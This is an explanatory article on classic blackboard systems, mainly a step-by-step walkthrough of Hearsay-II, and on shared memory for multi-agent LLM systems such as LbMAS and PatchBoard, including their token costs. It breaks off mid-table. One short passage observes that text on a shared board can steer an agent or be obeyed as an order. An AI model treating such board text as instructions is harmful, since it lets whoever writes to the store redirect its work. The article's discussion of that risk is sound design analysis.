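# Lessons from blackboard systems for shared memory among LLM agents

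## What a blackboard system is, and what LLM agents share today

A blackboard system is a computer program in which independent specialist modules work on one problem by reading and writing a common store of partial solutions. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed the design in the 1970s for Hearsay-II, a program that recognised spoken sentences, and other groups applied it to sonar, protein chemistry and process control. Many programs that use large language models now have a similar design. Several copies of a model, each with its own instructions, work on one task and leave their results where the others can read them.

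Blackboard systems are usually introduced by analogy with a group of people. Corkill's *Blackboard Systems*, a 1991 article for software developers, describes specialists sitting beside a large blackboard, none of whom could solve the problem alone. Someone writes the problem and the first data on the board. Each specialist watches the board and adds a contribution when there is enough information to make one, which may allow another specialist to contribute. The specialists do not communicate directly. If several want to write at once, someone has to choose among them. Corkill notes that having only one piece of chalk would determine who writes, but would favour the fastest specialist over the most suitable one.

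### Board, knowledge sources and control

The blackboard, or board for short, is the common store where all modules of a system read and write partial solutions. It holds the input data, intermediate results, alternatives still under consideration and eventually the answer. Changes to the board make other modules eligible to run. Most boards are divided so that a module can find relevant entries without searching everything. Hearsay-II divided its board into levels, such as syllables, words and phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, a partial interpretation that might be wrong.

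A knowledge source is an independent specialist module with a condition and an action. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980), the condition describes the situations in which the module may contribute, and the action specifies the contribution. Programmers choose how each module works internally, so one may apply rules, another a neural network, and a third a numerical procedure. A knowledge source needs no information about the other modules, not even that they exist, but it must be able to interpret what they write. Developers can therefore add, improve or remove one without changing the rest. A knowledge source may have many actions waiting at once, one for each place on the blackboard where its condition holds.

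The control component decides which waiting action runs next. It is separate from the knowledge sources and has to choose without their expertise, because otherwise adding a knowledge source would mean rewriting the control program. In Corkill's account, each knowledge source quickly estimates what it would contribute and what resources it would need, and the control component ranks the estimates.

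A blackboard system needs closely interacting modules and a separate control mechanism as well as a common store. Corkill's extreme example of a program with only the store is a set of FORTRAN routines that exchange data through COMMON, a block of memory they can all access. Many current LLM systems also have a common store but lack the other two features.

A module can write to a blackboard without naming a recipient. In message passing it has to name one, and the result is lost if that recipient has crashed or hasn't been written yet. A blackboard entry can go unused for a long time. Corkill considers this a strength, because the value of an early result may become clear only after other modules have solved related parts of the problem, and the system then doesn't have to compute it again. The drawback is that modules reading the blackboard have to find the few relevant entries among everything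 the others have written.

Calling modules in a fixed order avoids that search. Most signal-processing programs work this way, as a pipeline that segments the signal, then identifies the segments, and so on. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) contrasts the pipeline with HASP, a blackboard program that identified ships from underwater sound. HASP took in data at many points, and its later conclusions fed back into earlier steps, so a report of a ship due in the area could affect how it interpreted an ambiguous sound. Hearsay-II had no fixed sequence either. Its word-recognition module ran when a syllable hypothesis appeared on the board, without another module calling it. A flexible order is useful when nobody can say beforehand which step will be the most informative, but it is mostly overhead when the right order is known.

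### From Hearsay-I to the toolkits of the 1980s

The line begins with Hearsay-I, which the Carnegie-Mellon group developed in 1971–72 and which had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, a tutorial by Erman and Lesser, explains that experience with Hearsay-I led to the more general design of its successor. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, calls Hearsay-II the first blackboard system and dates it to 1971–76. Its builders say they started in 1973; 1971 fits the start of the five-year speech programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some recent articles on LLM agents give 1980 or 1985, the years of much-cited publications. The group wrote about 40 knowledge sources in three years. The first complete configuration, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences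 wrong with a 250-word vocabulary. By September, a substantially different set of modules interpreted about 90 percent of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

The sonar work started in 1972, when scientists at Stanford University and the company Systems Control Technology began working on detecting vessels with underwater microphones. They spent part of the first year establishing that an existing method, which systematically generated and pruned candidate answers, did not suit the problem, and then adopted the Hearsay-II model. This project, called HASP, ended in autumn 1975 and used signal descriptions that people prepared by hand. Its successor, SIAP, ran from 1976 to early 1980. It automated that step and processed real ocean data in real time.

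Other researchers turned the machinery into general-purpose tools. Stanford's AGE ("Attempt to GEneralize") dates from 1977–82. *Hearsay-III* (Balzer, Erman and colleagues, 1980) extended Hearsay-II to work in any domain and kept a second blackboard for scheduling decisions. Stanford's BB1 went further and treated the choice of the next action as a problem to reason about in its own right. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Hayes-Roth, 1987) demonstrated BB1 on PROTEAN, a program that worked out the structure of proteins. GBB, which a group at the University of Massachusetts published in 1986, focused on efficient storage and retrieval. Few of these systems were used outside the laboratory. The one system that Corkill described as in daily use in 1991 advised the operators of a phosphorus furnace.

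### LLM agents and the stores they share

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with instructions and tools, so it can act as well as answer. An ordinary program runs the loop and sends the model the instructions, the task and the record so far. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as searching a folder or running code. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

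A model's context window is the text it can take into account in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In that call, the model can use only this text and what training has fixed in its parameters. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the usual arrangement as episodic, meaning that the agent resets when it finishes its task and loses its observations. Agents that cooperate, or that work on something for weeks, therefore need a store outside the model. Shared state is any such store that several LLM agents read and write. An entry in it affects an agent only after the surrounding program copies it into that agent's context window.

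Four kinds of store are common in 2026. One is the state object, used by LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain. The developer defines a workflow as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code or calls to a model, and all nodes share one set of named fields. Each node receives the current values and returns changes to some of them. The state object closely resembles a blackboard, but the graph's edges determine which node can follow which, so the developer sets much of the control before the work begins.

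A common message history is simpler still. Every agent appends its contributions to one transcript and reads the whole transcript. Nothing is lost on the way to a reader, but each agent also reads the parts that do not concern it. A database allows selective reading. The agent, or the program around it, sends a query and gets back matching records, often matched by meaning rather than exact words. Records that do not match the query stay out of the context window, however important they are, and a strong match may be out of date. Ding and colleagues describe a case in which a summary overrides fresh evidence months later because it "retrieves more strongly".

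The last kind is a set of files, usually in a code repository. Agents that write software already work there, and version control records each committed change and its author. Besides the code, the files may hold plans, notes and to-do lists.

Two projects revive the blackboard design by name. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) presents LbMAS as the first blackboard system made of LLM agents. Its agents communicate only through the board, and a language model picks who acts. *Blackboard Multi-Agent Systems for Information Discovery in Data Science* describes Google's data-discovery system, in which a central agent posts requests on a board and agents that each look after one part of a large data collection respond if they can help.

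### A blackboard that nobody planned

Other teams build something like a board without intending to. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a case from the consultancy Thoughtworks. Ten engineers in Barcelona spent four days building a practice version of the system an airline uses to reorganise flights, crews and passengers after a disruption. They directed many coding agents at once, all working in one repository from one specification with numbered sections. Each agent wrote a plan for its section, stored it in the repository and updated it as the work went on.

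The plans became a means of communication by accident. So many agents were changing the code that the automatic builds kept failing, so the engineers told the agents to commit their work continually and bring in everyone else's latest changes each time. This shared the agents' plans along with the code. One agent was writing the component that checks whether a recovery plan breaks any constraints, while another was writing the search for such plans, which depends on the checker. When one agent marked a line of its plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. Once the line was finished, the other agent received the update and notes on how the work had been done. The engineers noticed this and began to use it. They told one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that someone else was building and to integrate it when it arrived, and it did.

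The team abandoned this arrangement because the frequent commits overloaded the system that builds and tests the code. It went back to sharing larger, finished pieces of work, and the agents no longer got continuous updates on one another's progress. Edwards-Alexander traced the behaviour to a single prompt but doubts that it could be reproduced reliably, and has begun a separate tool for the purpose, outside version control. The article is one participant's account of one week, with no comparison run, so it does not establish how much the plans sped up the work. It does show that agents can get a shared board with little setup. By Corkill's standard, the arrangement lacked control, because the engineers decided what each session would work on and the agents had to check for relevant changes themselves, with no mechanism to notify them.

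### What changes when the modules are language models

A knowledge source was a fixed program with a narrow task. In Hearsay-II, each one typically ran to about 30 pages of code and took one or two people between two months and three years to write. A paragraph of text can give an LLM agent a new speciality. In Han and Zhang's system, a language model creates suitable experts for each question, each with an identity and a short description of its expertise. Because LLM agents are general, they also have less need for the shared notation that older designers had to agree on so that every module could interpret it. The agents in Barcelona picked up one another's plans without a formal schema. But experts of this sort may all be the same model under different titles, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among modules with separate origins.

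Reading the blackboard took little computation in the classical systems. Each knowledge source in Hearsay-II specified in advance which kinds of change would trigger it, and when one occurred, the system gave it pointers to the relevant entries. In LbMAS, each selected agent receives the whole board as its prompt. If every contribution is 300 words long and no agent deletes anything, the second call reads 300 words, the third reads 600, and so on, for a total of 300 × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 words over *N* calls. Twelve calls write 3,600 words and read 19,800. Twenty-four calls write twice as much but read 82,800 words, roughly four times as much. Users of commercial models pay for the text a model reads as well as what it writes, and each call can take seconds or minutes, during which other agents may change the board.

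What an LLM agent reads on the board can also change how it behaves. In a blackboard system, a wrong entry could lead a knowledge source to a wrong conclusion, but it could not alter the source's program. An LLM agent receives its instructions and the board's contents as text in the same context window, so a confident but mistaken note may steer its reasoning, and it may obey a sentence that happens to read like an order.

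## How Hearsay-II understood one sentence

Erman and colleagues published a 39-step account of Hearsay-II interpreting a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Early on, the system rated a wrong reading of the first two words above the right one, but it still found the correct sentence. The account differs from the actual run in a few minor details and omits actions that were queued but never ran.

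### The task, the levels and the modules

Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of abstracts of papers on artificial intelligence. A user could ask "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?" and then narrow the list with a question such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The vocabulary had 1,011 words, counting plurals and other inflected forms separately, and included many researchers' surnames.

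The developers also wrote a grammar that defined the legal sentences. It had the categories Author, Topic and Year where an ordinary grammar would have Noun, so it excluded many sentences that were good English but made no sense as requests to this database. On average, 17 different words could follow a given word, but up to 300 could follow some words, such as "about".

The blackboard had a level for each stage between sound and sentence. The segment level, near the bottom, divided the recording into short stretches of sound. The levels above it were for syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. A word sequence was a run of neighbouring words that had passed a quick check, and a phrase was one that the full grammar accepted. Every hypothesis had a label such as FELDMAN, a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Two hypotheses on the same level were rivals if their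 times overlapped significantly.

Thirteen knowledge sources worked on the board in the version of September 1976. Their names are mostly abbreviations.

| Job | Knowledge source | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the sound | SEG | Divided the signal into segments and labelled them |
| Finding words | POM | Proposed syllables from the segments |
| | MOW | Proposed words from the syllables |
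| | WORD-CTL | Set how many words MOW should propose |
| Forming first phrases | WORD-SEQ | Joined neighbouring words into short sequences |
| | WORD-SEQ-CTL | Set how many sequences WORD-SEQ should propose |
| | PARSE | Checked each sequence against the full grammar |
| Extending phrases | PREDICT | Listed every word the grammar allowed next to a phrase |
| | VERIFY | Compared each listed word with the sound |
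| | CONCAT | Joined a verified word to its phrase |
| Rating and finishing | RPOL | Rated each new or changed hypothesis |
| | STOP | Ended the search and chose the result |
| | SEMANT | Turned the chosen sentence into a database request |

Some of these modules worked upwards from the sound and others downwards from the grammar. MOW, for example, proposed a word when the right syllables seemed to be present. PREDICT proposed a word when the grammar allowed it next to a phrase already on the board, and VERIFY then checked for it in the recording. WORD-CTL and WORD-SEQ-CTL posted goals on the board that set how much MOW and WORD-SEQ should produce, so the developers could change the search policy without changing MOW or WORD-SEQ.

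### One cycle

The system ran one program at a time, in a repeating cycle. Suppose POM has just written a new syllable on the board. New syllables trigger MOW, so a monitor program detects the change and puts MOW's condition program in a queue.

When that condition program runs, it searches the board for syllables that MOW could use. If it finds some, it queues MOW's action and gives the scheduler the set of hypotheses that satisfied the condition. It also gives the scheduler a rough description of what the action will probably write, in this case new words covering at least the time span of the syllables.

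The scheduler then calculates a priority for everything in the queue and runs the program with the highest one. If that is MOW's action, new words appear on the board, the monitor detects them, and the cycle begins again. According to Erman and Lesser, more than 200 tasks were often waiting at once. RPOL in effect did not compete for turns, because it ran at high priority immediately after any action that created or changed a hypothesis. The published account therefore omits RPOL's turns, as well as those of the condition programs.

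### From sound to four starting points

Steps 1 to 5 turned the recording into a first set of words. SEG divided the signal into segments and estimated how well each segment matched each of 98 speech sounds. WORD-CTL and WORD-SEQ-CTL posted their goals. POM then proposed broad classes of syllables, such as a stop consonant followed by an A-like vowel, usually with three to eight alternatives for each syllable position.

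MOW looked up each class in a dictionary arranged by syllable, which typically gave about 50 candidate words per position. It compared the candidates with the segments, wrote the most promising on the board and kept the rest in its own memory for later use. The board now held 90 words, of which four were correct: ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN. Two words that the speaker had said, ANY and FEIGENBAUM, were missing. This was close to MOW's usual result, since its first selection typically included only about 75 percent of the spoken words.

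These early steps ran in a fixed order, each level finishing before the next began. An earlier version had passed interesting hypotheses up and down between the low levels as soon as they appeared. The developers gave that up because the ratings of segments, syllables and single words were too inaccurate to show which hypotheses deserved attention.

At step 6, WORD-SEQ looked for neighbouring words that supported one another. It used a table showing, for every ordered pair of words in the vocabulary, whether the pair could occur in a legal sentence. Only 1.7 percent of pairs could. A second test checked whether the end of one word and the start of the next fitted together in the recording. WORD-SEQ wrote four sequences on the board:

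- ARE, at the very start of the utterance, with a rating of 97
- AND FELDMAN, at the very end, with a rating of 90
- EIGHT, with a rating of 85
- SHAW AND MARVIN, with a rating of 75

The developers called such sequences islands because the system could extend its interpretation from each one in either direction. The first two islands were correct. EIGHT was wrong and covered only 0.09 seconds, around the point where "any" ended and "by" began. SHAW AND MARVIN was also wrong and mostly covered the time when the speaker was saying "Feigenbaum".

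In steps 7 to 10, PARSE tested the four sequences against the full grammar. Each could occur in some legal sentence, so all four passed, and the grammar did not yet rule out the two wrong ones.

### A wrong word takes the lead

Step 11 extended ARE to the right. PREDICT listed 292 words that the grammar allowed there, more than a quarter of the vocabulary. VERIFY compared them with the sound that followed ARE and rejected 277. Of the 15 that remained, the highest-rated was REDDY, the surname of one of Hearsay-II's developers, at 85. The correct word, ANY, came second with 65. HUGH and YOU followed with 55 each.

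REDDY and ANY covered almost the same part of the recording, so at most one of them could be right, but CONCAT built a phrase from each. ARE REDDY received a rating of 91 at step 12, and ARE ANY received 86 at step 13. A program that always extended its highest-rated new phrase would next have looked for words after ARE REDDY.

The scheduler followed a more cautious policy. Neither REDDY nor ANY had a high enough rating for it to continue from them straight away, so it turned to other phrases that looked almost as good. Step 14 extended AND FELDMAN to the left. PREDICT listed 100 words, VERIFY rejected 76, and FEIGENBAUM scored highest, at 80. Four other surnames, WEIZENBAUM, ULLMAN, NORMAN and NEWBORN, scored 70.

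Both words that MOW had missed were now on the board. Each was added as a prediction from a correct island, after the grammar had reduced the number of words VERIFY had to check and specified where to check for them.

In step 15, the system tried to extend EIGHT and failed. In the published account, the list of results shows VERIFY accepting NINE after EIGHT with a rating of 80, but according to the commentary, no predicted word passed. In either case, the system had to reject EIGHT, because it rejected any phrase that it could not extend on one side. The grammar allowed only SEVEN before EIGHT, and SEVEN did not match the sound.

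### Two islands meet

CONCAT joined FEIGENBAUM to AND FELDMAN at step 16, and the resulting phrase had a rating of 85. The scheduler kept working on this end of the sentence for the next nine steps. Priority depended on length as well as rating. FEIGENBAUM covered 0.78 seconds of sound and REDDY 0.26, so FEIGENBAUM had higher priority despite its lower rating.

The next task was to find the word before FEIGENBAUM. PREDICT listed eight possibilities at step 17, and VERIFY rejected only DISCUSS. MOW had already put BY and ABOUT on the board at step 5, and VERIFY added NOT, ED, CITE, QUOTE and CITES. CONCAT then built four longer phrases with almost identical ratings. The one starting with BY was rated 84, and those starting with ABOUT, CITE and NOT were each rated 83.

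The phrases differed in how well the words that could precede them matched the sound. The grammar allowed only WHAT before ABOUT, and WHAT matched so badly that it was rated 10. The best word before CITE was THESE, rated 25. PREDICT listed ten words that could come before BY. VERIFY rejected five of them and found two on the board, THESE, rated 25, and ANY, rated 65. The scheduler did not try to extend the phrase starting with NOT before a complete sentence appeared.

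ANY was on the board because in step 11 VERIFY had checked the words that could follow ARE. A search from the end of the sentence could therefore use a result from a search that began at the start. PREDICT, VERIFY and CONCAT needed no instructions for combining the two searches, since both searches worked on the same store and had reached the same word.

At step 25, CONCAT added ANY to the front of BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN. It also found that ANY was the last word of another phrase, ARE ANY. It checked that the combination was grammatical and merged the two into ARE ANY BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN. This phrase spanned the whole utterance and had a rating of 85.

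The merge saved time because the system did not have to predict, verify and join the remaining words one by one, and because the long new phrase lowered the priority of work on competing phrases. Such merges occurred in about half of all runs with this grammar, and about 80 percent of the merges produced a correct phrase. With more complex grammars, merges were more frequent but only about 35 percent were correct, presumably because those grammars are looser and let more wrong pieces fit together.

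The first complete sentence was not necessarily the best one, so the search continued. At step 26, STOP deactivated several dozen hypotheses that had little chance of leading to a sentence rated above 85. ARE REDDY remained active, and between steps 27 and 37 the system finally explored it, together with ARE HUGH and ARE YOU.

The best word after ARE REDDY, the early favourite, was CITED, rated 60, which lowered the phrase's rating from 91 to 80. The next word was BY. After that the grammar allowed only ANY, which matched the sound there with a rating of just 30. ARE HUGH led only to NAGEL, rated 40, and ARE YOU to REGULARLY and ALWAYS, rated 25 and 15. At step 38 no waiting action had a high enough priority to justify going on, and STOP accepted the sentence from step 25. SEMANT then translated it into a request to narrow the current list of papers to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

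### Why the early error did no lasting harm

One reason is that the system kept both readings. When VERIFY put REDDY on the board with a rating 20 points above that of ANY, ANY stayed on the board too. To choose between them, the system needed to know which words came next, and it did not know that yet. ARE ANY then sat untouched for twelve steps, until the phrase from the other end reached it. If the board had kept only the highest-rated word for each stretch of sound, CONCAT would have had nothing to merge that phrase with at step 25.

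This version of Hearsay-II always kept alternative hypotheses. In *A Retrospective View of the Hearsay-II Architecture*, Lesser and Erman (1977) explain that the system created new hypotheses instead of revising the ratings of existing ones, and as a side effect never deleted any from the board. When STOP deactivated a hypothesis, the system did no further work on it but left it on the board.

The other reason is that the system could reach the correct sentence from more than one starting point. If ANY had disappeared at step 11, the phrase BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN would still have led PREDICT to list ANY at step 23, and VERIFY could have compared it with the recording again. The system could then have continued left to ARE. This would have taken more steps, but it would not have depended on the choice between REDDY and ANY at the start. Erman and colleagues mention other runs in which knowledge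 source errors prevented the system from completing the sentence from one correct island, and it completed the sentence from another.

The wrong starting points also used little computing time, because a hypothesis on the board needed much only if the scheduler built on it. Hearsay-II tried to extend EIGHT only once. It never extended SHAW AND MARVIN, because the phrases at both ends of the sentence always looked more promising.

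Hearsay-II could not have reached the right sentence without the word FEIGENBAUM, which MOW had left out of its first selection. If VERIFY had also rejected the word when comparing it with the sound, neither the second island nor the surviving alternatives could have produced the sentence. WORD-SEQ could create more islands when the search stalled, but they would have needed the word too.

To measure how much the extra starting points contributed, the developers compared the usual method with a version that began only at the start of the utterance and worked from left to right. The usual method had an error rate of 33 percent on the test utterances, against 53 percent for the left-to-right version. On the utterances that both got right, the usual method took 70 percent as much processing time. However, the left-to-right version also began from single words, while the usual method began from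 sequences such as AND FELDMAN.

That difference seems to have mattered. Two other groups in the same research programme, at Bolt Beranek and Newman and at the Stanford Research Institute, used single words as their islands and found that starting from islands was worse than some forms of left-to-right search. The Hearsay-II group also did worse with single-word islands. Erman and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the first ratings, which were much more reliable for sequences of several words than for single words.

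## What is written on the board and what is kept off it

Hearsay-II used a single record format for all hypotheses, so in the Feigenbaum example a syllable and a nearly complete sentence had the same form on the board. Each module could store its private data however its developer liked. The developers therefore had to decide which results to share, and some of their early choices made the system very slow. Designers of LLM systems face the same decision, but for them most of the overhead comes from reading the board.

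### One form for every entry

A hypothesis had a level, a label, times, a credibility rating and a one-word status, such as "unrated", "verified" or "rejected". Erman and Lesser note that the times could be approximate.

Links connected entries on different levels in an AND/OR graph, which can record that a phrase needs all of its words, or that either of two syllables would support the same word. A module could find the evidence for a hypothesis by following the links downwards.

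Every entry had a level and a time, so the board worked like a grid, and a module could look up the entries in any part of it. A module could also search by other properties, for example to find all syllables longer than 250 milliseconds. Modules read and changed entries only through a common set of procedures called the blackboard handler. With each change, the handler updated an index of entries by time and a record of the highest-rated hypothesis in each stretch of the recording.

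The uniform format saved the developers a lot of work because they could use the same procedures to store, search, display and debug entries at every level, such as syllables and phrases. It also made modules easier to replace, since most dealt with only two levels and a new version had to match only those kinds of entry. Any module could add an attribute to a hypothesis to pass on information that the standard attributes did not cover, but other modules could use it only if their developers knew what it meant.

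Each module's permanent knowledge stayed off the board. The grammar, for instance, was a compact network inside the syntax module, with its own search procedures. Closely related knowledge sources could also share code and built-in data directly, which made them somewhat less independent than the general design implied.

### What did not fit on the board

An early parser kept its partial work on the board. Lesser and Erman reported in their 1977 retrospective that the parser became about 100 times faster when the developers moved that work to a private structure.

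Writing to the board took much more work than storing a value, because the handler had to update its indexes and the system had to check whether the change should trigger another module. The extra work was worthwhile for a finished phrase, which PREDICT could extend, but not for an intermediate step that only the parser would use.

Once the work moved off the board, other modules could no longer read a partial parse or build on it. The scheduler also could not interrupt a parse for more promising work, because Hearsay-II ran every action to completion. A private structure therefore suits work that one module can finish quickly by itself.

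Lesser and Erman also found that no module could treat a network of linked entries as one unit. The interpretation BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN, for example, consisted of a phrase linked to words, which were linked in turn to syllables and segments. To compare two whole interpretations of this kind, a module had to follow the links and examine the entries one by one. The uniform format made single entries easy to handle but could not represent a group of them.

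### The redesign of 1976

Configuration C1 was the complete version of January 1976, and configuration C2 was the complete version of September 1976. The developers changed the knowledge sources but kept the board and the general method of control.

| | C1, January 1976 | C2, September 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 250 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences interpreted correctly | about 10% | 85–90% |
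| Million instructions per second of speech | 85 | 85, later about 60 |

The retrospective gives 85 percent for C2, and the tutorial gives 90 percent. The tutorial's figure comes from a test on 22 new sentences averaging seven words, so about 20 counted as correct. A sentence counted as correct if Hearsay-II understood the request, even if it got a word wrong. It recognised every word in 16 of the 22 sentences, or 73 percent. The fall from 85 to 60 million instructions came from what Erman and Lesser call trivial changes to the implementation.

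C2 handled a vocabulary four times as large without using more computation. So many modules changed at once that these figures cannot show how much any single decision contributed, including decisions about what to keep private. They do show that the uniform board still worked after a major redesign. The developers replaced most of the speech knowledge in eight months without having to replace the system around it.

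### Free text and typed entries

Many LLM systems have no equivalent of Hearsay-II's entry. Their agents write messages in ordinary language for other agents to interpret. Han and Zhang's system, LbMAS, is slightly stricter because it prompts its agents to reply in JSON, a text format for named and nested fields, but a generated expert still puts its whole contribution into one field called "output".

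Free text makes it hard to refer to a particular entry. In Hearsay-II, a module could examine or change a hypothesis by using its name. In LbMAS, the agent that removes useless messages has to copy the exact text of each one, and the critic has to write whose message is wrong and which message it means. Free text also leaves readers to work out whether a sentence is a result, a plan or a guess.

*Beyond Text-Passing* argues that relying on free text makes multi-agent systems less consistent, less efficient and harder to audit. It proposes a shared model of the world with typed fields and rules that must always hold. A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a number, a date or one of four permitted statuses, so the program can reject a value of the wrong kind before another agent reads it.

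Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBoard*, built and tested a board of this kind. At the start of a task, a language model called the Architect writes a schema, which defines the board's fields and the values they may hold. It also defines the worker agents, what each may read and write, and which changes call which worker. PatchBoard therefore gets a new format for each task, unlike Hearsay-II, where programmers chose one format for all sentences.

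A worker never edits the board itself. It proposes a patch, a short list of changes that each name a location on the board. One worker might add a claim to the list of claims, for example, and another might change that claim's status. An ordinary program called the kernel then does the following:

1. It checks that the patch is well formed and that the worker may write to those locations.
2. It applies the patch to a temporary copy of the board.
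3. It checks the copy against the schema and any further rules for the task.
4. It makes the change permanent if every check succeeds. Otherwise it leaves the board as it was and logs the reason.

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. In one run, the agent choosing the actions washed the apple and then tried to put it on the table without first going there. A second agent, the verifier, marked the action as impossible. The kernel logged the rejected action and added the verifier's hint to the board. On the next attempt, the first agent went to the table.

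The comparison covered 126 games, each played five times with a limit of 20 steps. All systems used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus. Flock, an open-source blackboard framework, ran with a planner and an executor, and LangGraph ran with a supervisor and three other agents. The last column of the table is the tokens per success multiplied by the success rate.

| System | Games solved, of 630 | Success rate | Tokens per success | Tokens per game |
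|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 | 84.6% | 45,500 | about 38,500 |
| Flock | 388 | 61.6% | 64,200 | about 39,500 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 30.8% | 368,300 | about 113,400 |

PatchBoard and Flock used almost the same number of tokens per game, so PatchBoard used fewer tokens per success almost entirely because it succeeded more often. The three systems also divided the work among their agents differently, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to the form of the entries.

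Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests that address that question more directly. In the first, they ran the same games with a plain blackboard and with a structured JSON blackboard that lacked PatchBoard's full set of checks. Both solved fewer games than PatchBoard, and the plain one cost far more per success. In the second, they removed parts of PatchBoard one at a time. Success dropped most when they removed the patches and schema and when they removed the limits on what each worker read. Removing the patches and schema also more than doubled the cost per success.

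The checks use few tokens. In one typical run of 40,300 tokens, the Architect's setup used 2,800, and the schema extracts, format instructions and other material for the workers' views used 600. Repeated calls to choose the next action used 26,100.

A schema cannot establish that an entry is true. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately inserted faults, malformed JSON got onto the plain board in 81 percent of cases, onto the structured one in 23 percent and onto PatchBoard in none. False claims got onto the same boards in 70, 66 and 43 percent of cases, respectively. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, PatchBoard was not clearly more accurate, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. ALFWorld suits a schema unusually well because the location of an apple and the success of a task are easy to define. In open-ended work, a schema that is too narrow may leave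 no place to record a useful discovery.

*RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding format. A language model extracts facts, evidence and tool results from the agents' output and stores each as a record with the author's role, the stage of the task, the time and a free-text content field. Programs can sort and select the records, and the content field can hold anything that fits in a sentence or two. This format is closer to Hearsay-II's uniform entry than PatchBoard's schema is, because every record has the same few fields whatever the task.

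### Public and private space in LbMAS

Han and Zhang divide the LbMAS board into a public space that all agents read and private spaces for smaller groups. When a conflict-resolver agent finds contradictory messages, it names the agents that wrote them. Those agents can discuss the contradiction in a private space, and each then writes a new message in the public space. The other agents read the new messages but not the discussion.

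A private space can also hold one agent's reflection on its own work, which is the closest parallel to the parser's private structure. But LbMAS agents have no memory of their own, so an agent has to find its earlier contributions on the board. In Hearsay-II, a knowledge source could keep partial results in its own data structures between turns, as MOW did with its spare candidate words.

Han and Zhang did not test the private spaces separately, but they did test the cleaner, the agent that deletes useless or repeated messages. When the cleaner only marked such messages and left them on the board, accuracy fell from 72.6 to 71.0 percent on the MATH benchmark, a difference of eight questions out of 500, and by less than one point on two other benchmarks. Although accuracy fell on all three, differences this small could be chance, since the models' answers vary from run to run.

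The reason to keep work private is different for LLM agents than it was for the parser. Once an agent has generated a sentence, writing it to a file takes almost no extra compute. Most of the extra compute is used afterwards, when every other agent has to read the sentence, often many times.

### The cost of everyone reading everything

Suppose that *n* agents work in rounds, that each writes *k* tokens per round, and that each reads the whole board at the start of every round. At the start of round *t*, the board holds *n* × *k* × (*t* − 1) tokens, and *n* agents read them. Over *r* rounds, the total is

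*n*² × *k* × *r*(*r* − 1)/2.

Five agents that each write 500 tokens a round for ten rounds write 25,000 tokens and read 562,500. In the last round alone, each agent reads 22,500 tokens. If the agents take turns within a round and also read what others have just written, the total read rises to 612,500. These figures exclude the instructions and task description, which every call also needs.

The number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of agents because each new agent both writes to the board and reads from it. Ten agents instead of five would write 50,000 tokens and read 2.25 million. Five agents working for twenty rounds would also write 50,000 tokens but read about 2.4 million.

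LbMAS limits this growth by stopping after at most four rounds and having only selected agents take part in each. On the 500 MATH questions, it read about 3.7 million tokens and wrote 1.05 million, a ratio of 3.5 to 1, compared with 22.5 to 1 in the example above. When Han and Zhang removed the selection step and let every agent decide for itself whether to respond, the total rose from 4.7 to 13.9 million tokens, and accuracy barely changed.

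Rereading a shared document also uses many tokens when the document does not grow. In an example from *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026), five agents each take 50 steps and receive the same 8,192-token plan at every step. Together they read about 2 million tokens, most of them unchanged since the previous step. Parakhin proposes a remedy from computer hardware, where a processor keeps a local copy of shared data and fetches it again only after another processor has changed it.

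In Parakhin's simulation, four agents shared three documents for 40 steps. Fetching a document again only after it changed cut the tokens sent by 95 percent when 5 percent of actions were writes, and by 84 percent when half were. But the simulation used no language model and counted only the tokens sent to agents. If an agent needs a document at every step, the document still has to be in its prompt each time, even if it hasn't changed. Parakhin replies that many current agents fetch documents through tools only when they need them. Those agents do save tokens, but how many depends on how often they can do without the document.

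### Summaries and selective views

Summarising the board can keep the amount each agent reads per round from growing as the work continues. Suppose that in the example with five agents and ten rounds, a language model reduces the board to 2,000 tokens before each round after the first. The agents then read 90,000 tokens in total. The summariser reads another 38,500, because it needs the previous summary and the newest contributions each time, and it writes 18,000. Together, the agents and summariser read 128,500 tokens, less than a quarter of the original 562,500.

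Ding and colleagues warn that condensing a record into a summary can remove the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even though the summary still does well on general tests of recall. PatchBoard reduces this risk by keeping identifiers in its summaries and leaving the full entries on the board, so a worker that needs the details can request them for a later call.

A selective view gives each agent only some of the entries, unchanged. Hearsay-II did this through its condition programs. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how useful each record is to an agent with a given role at a given stage. A program then ranks the records by estimated usefulness per token and adds them to the prompt until it reaches a limit of between 512 and 4,096 tokens.

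The experiments compared this method with giving every agent the full record and with using fixed rules for what each role receives. The tests were HotpotQA, ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Test | Full record | Fixed rules for each role | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: tokens | 5,100 | 3,850 | 3,630 |
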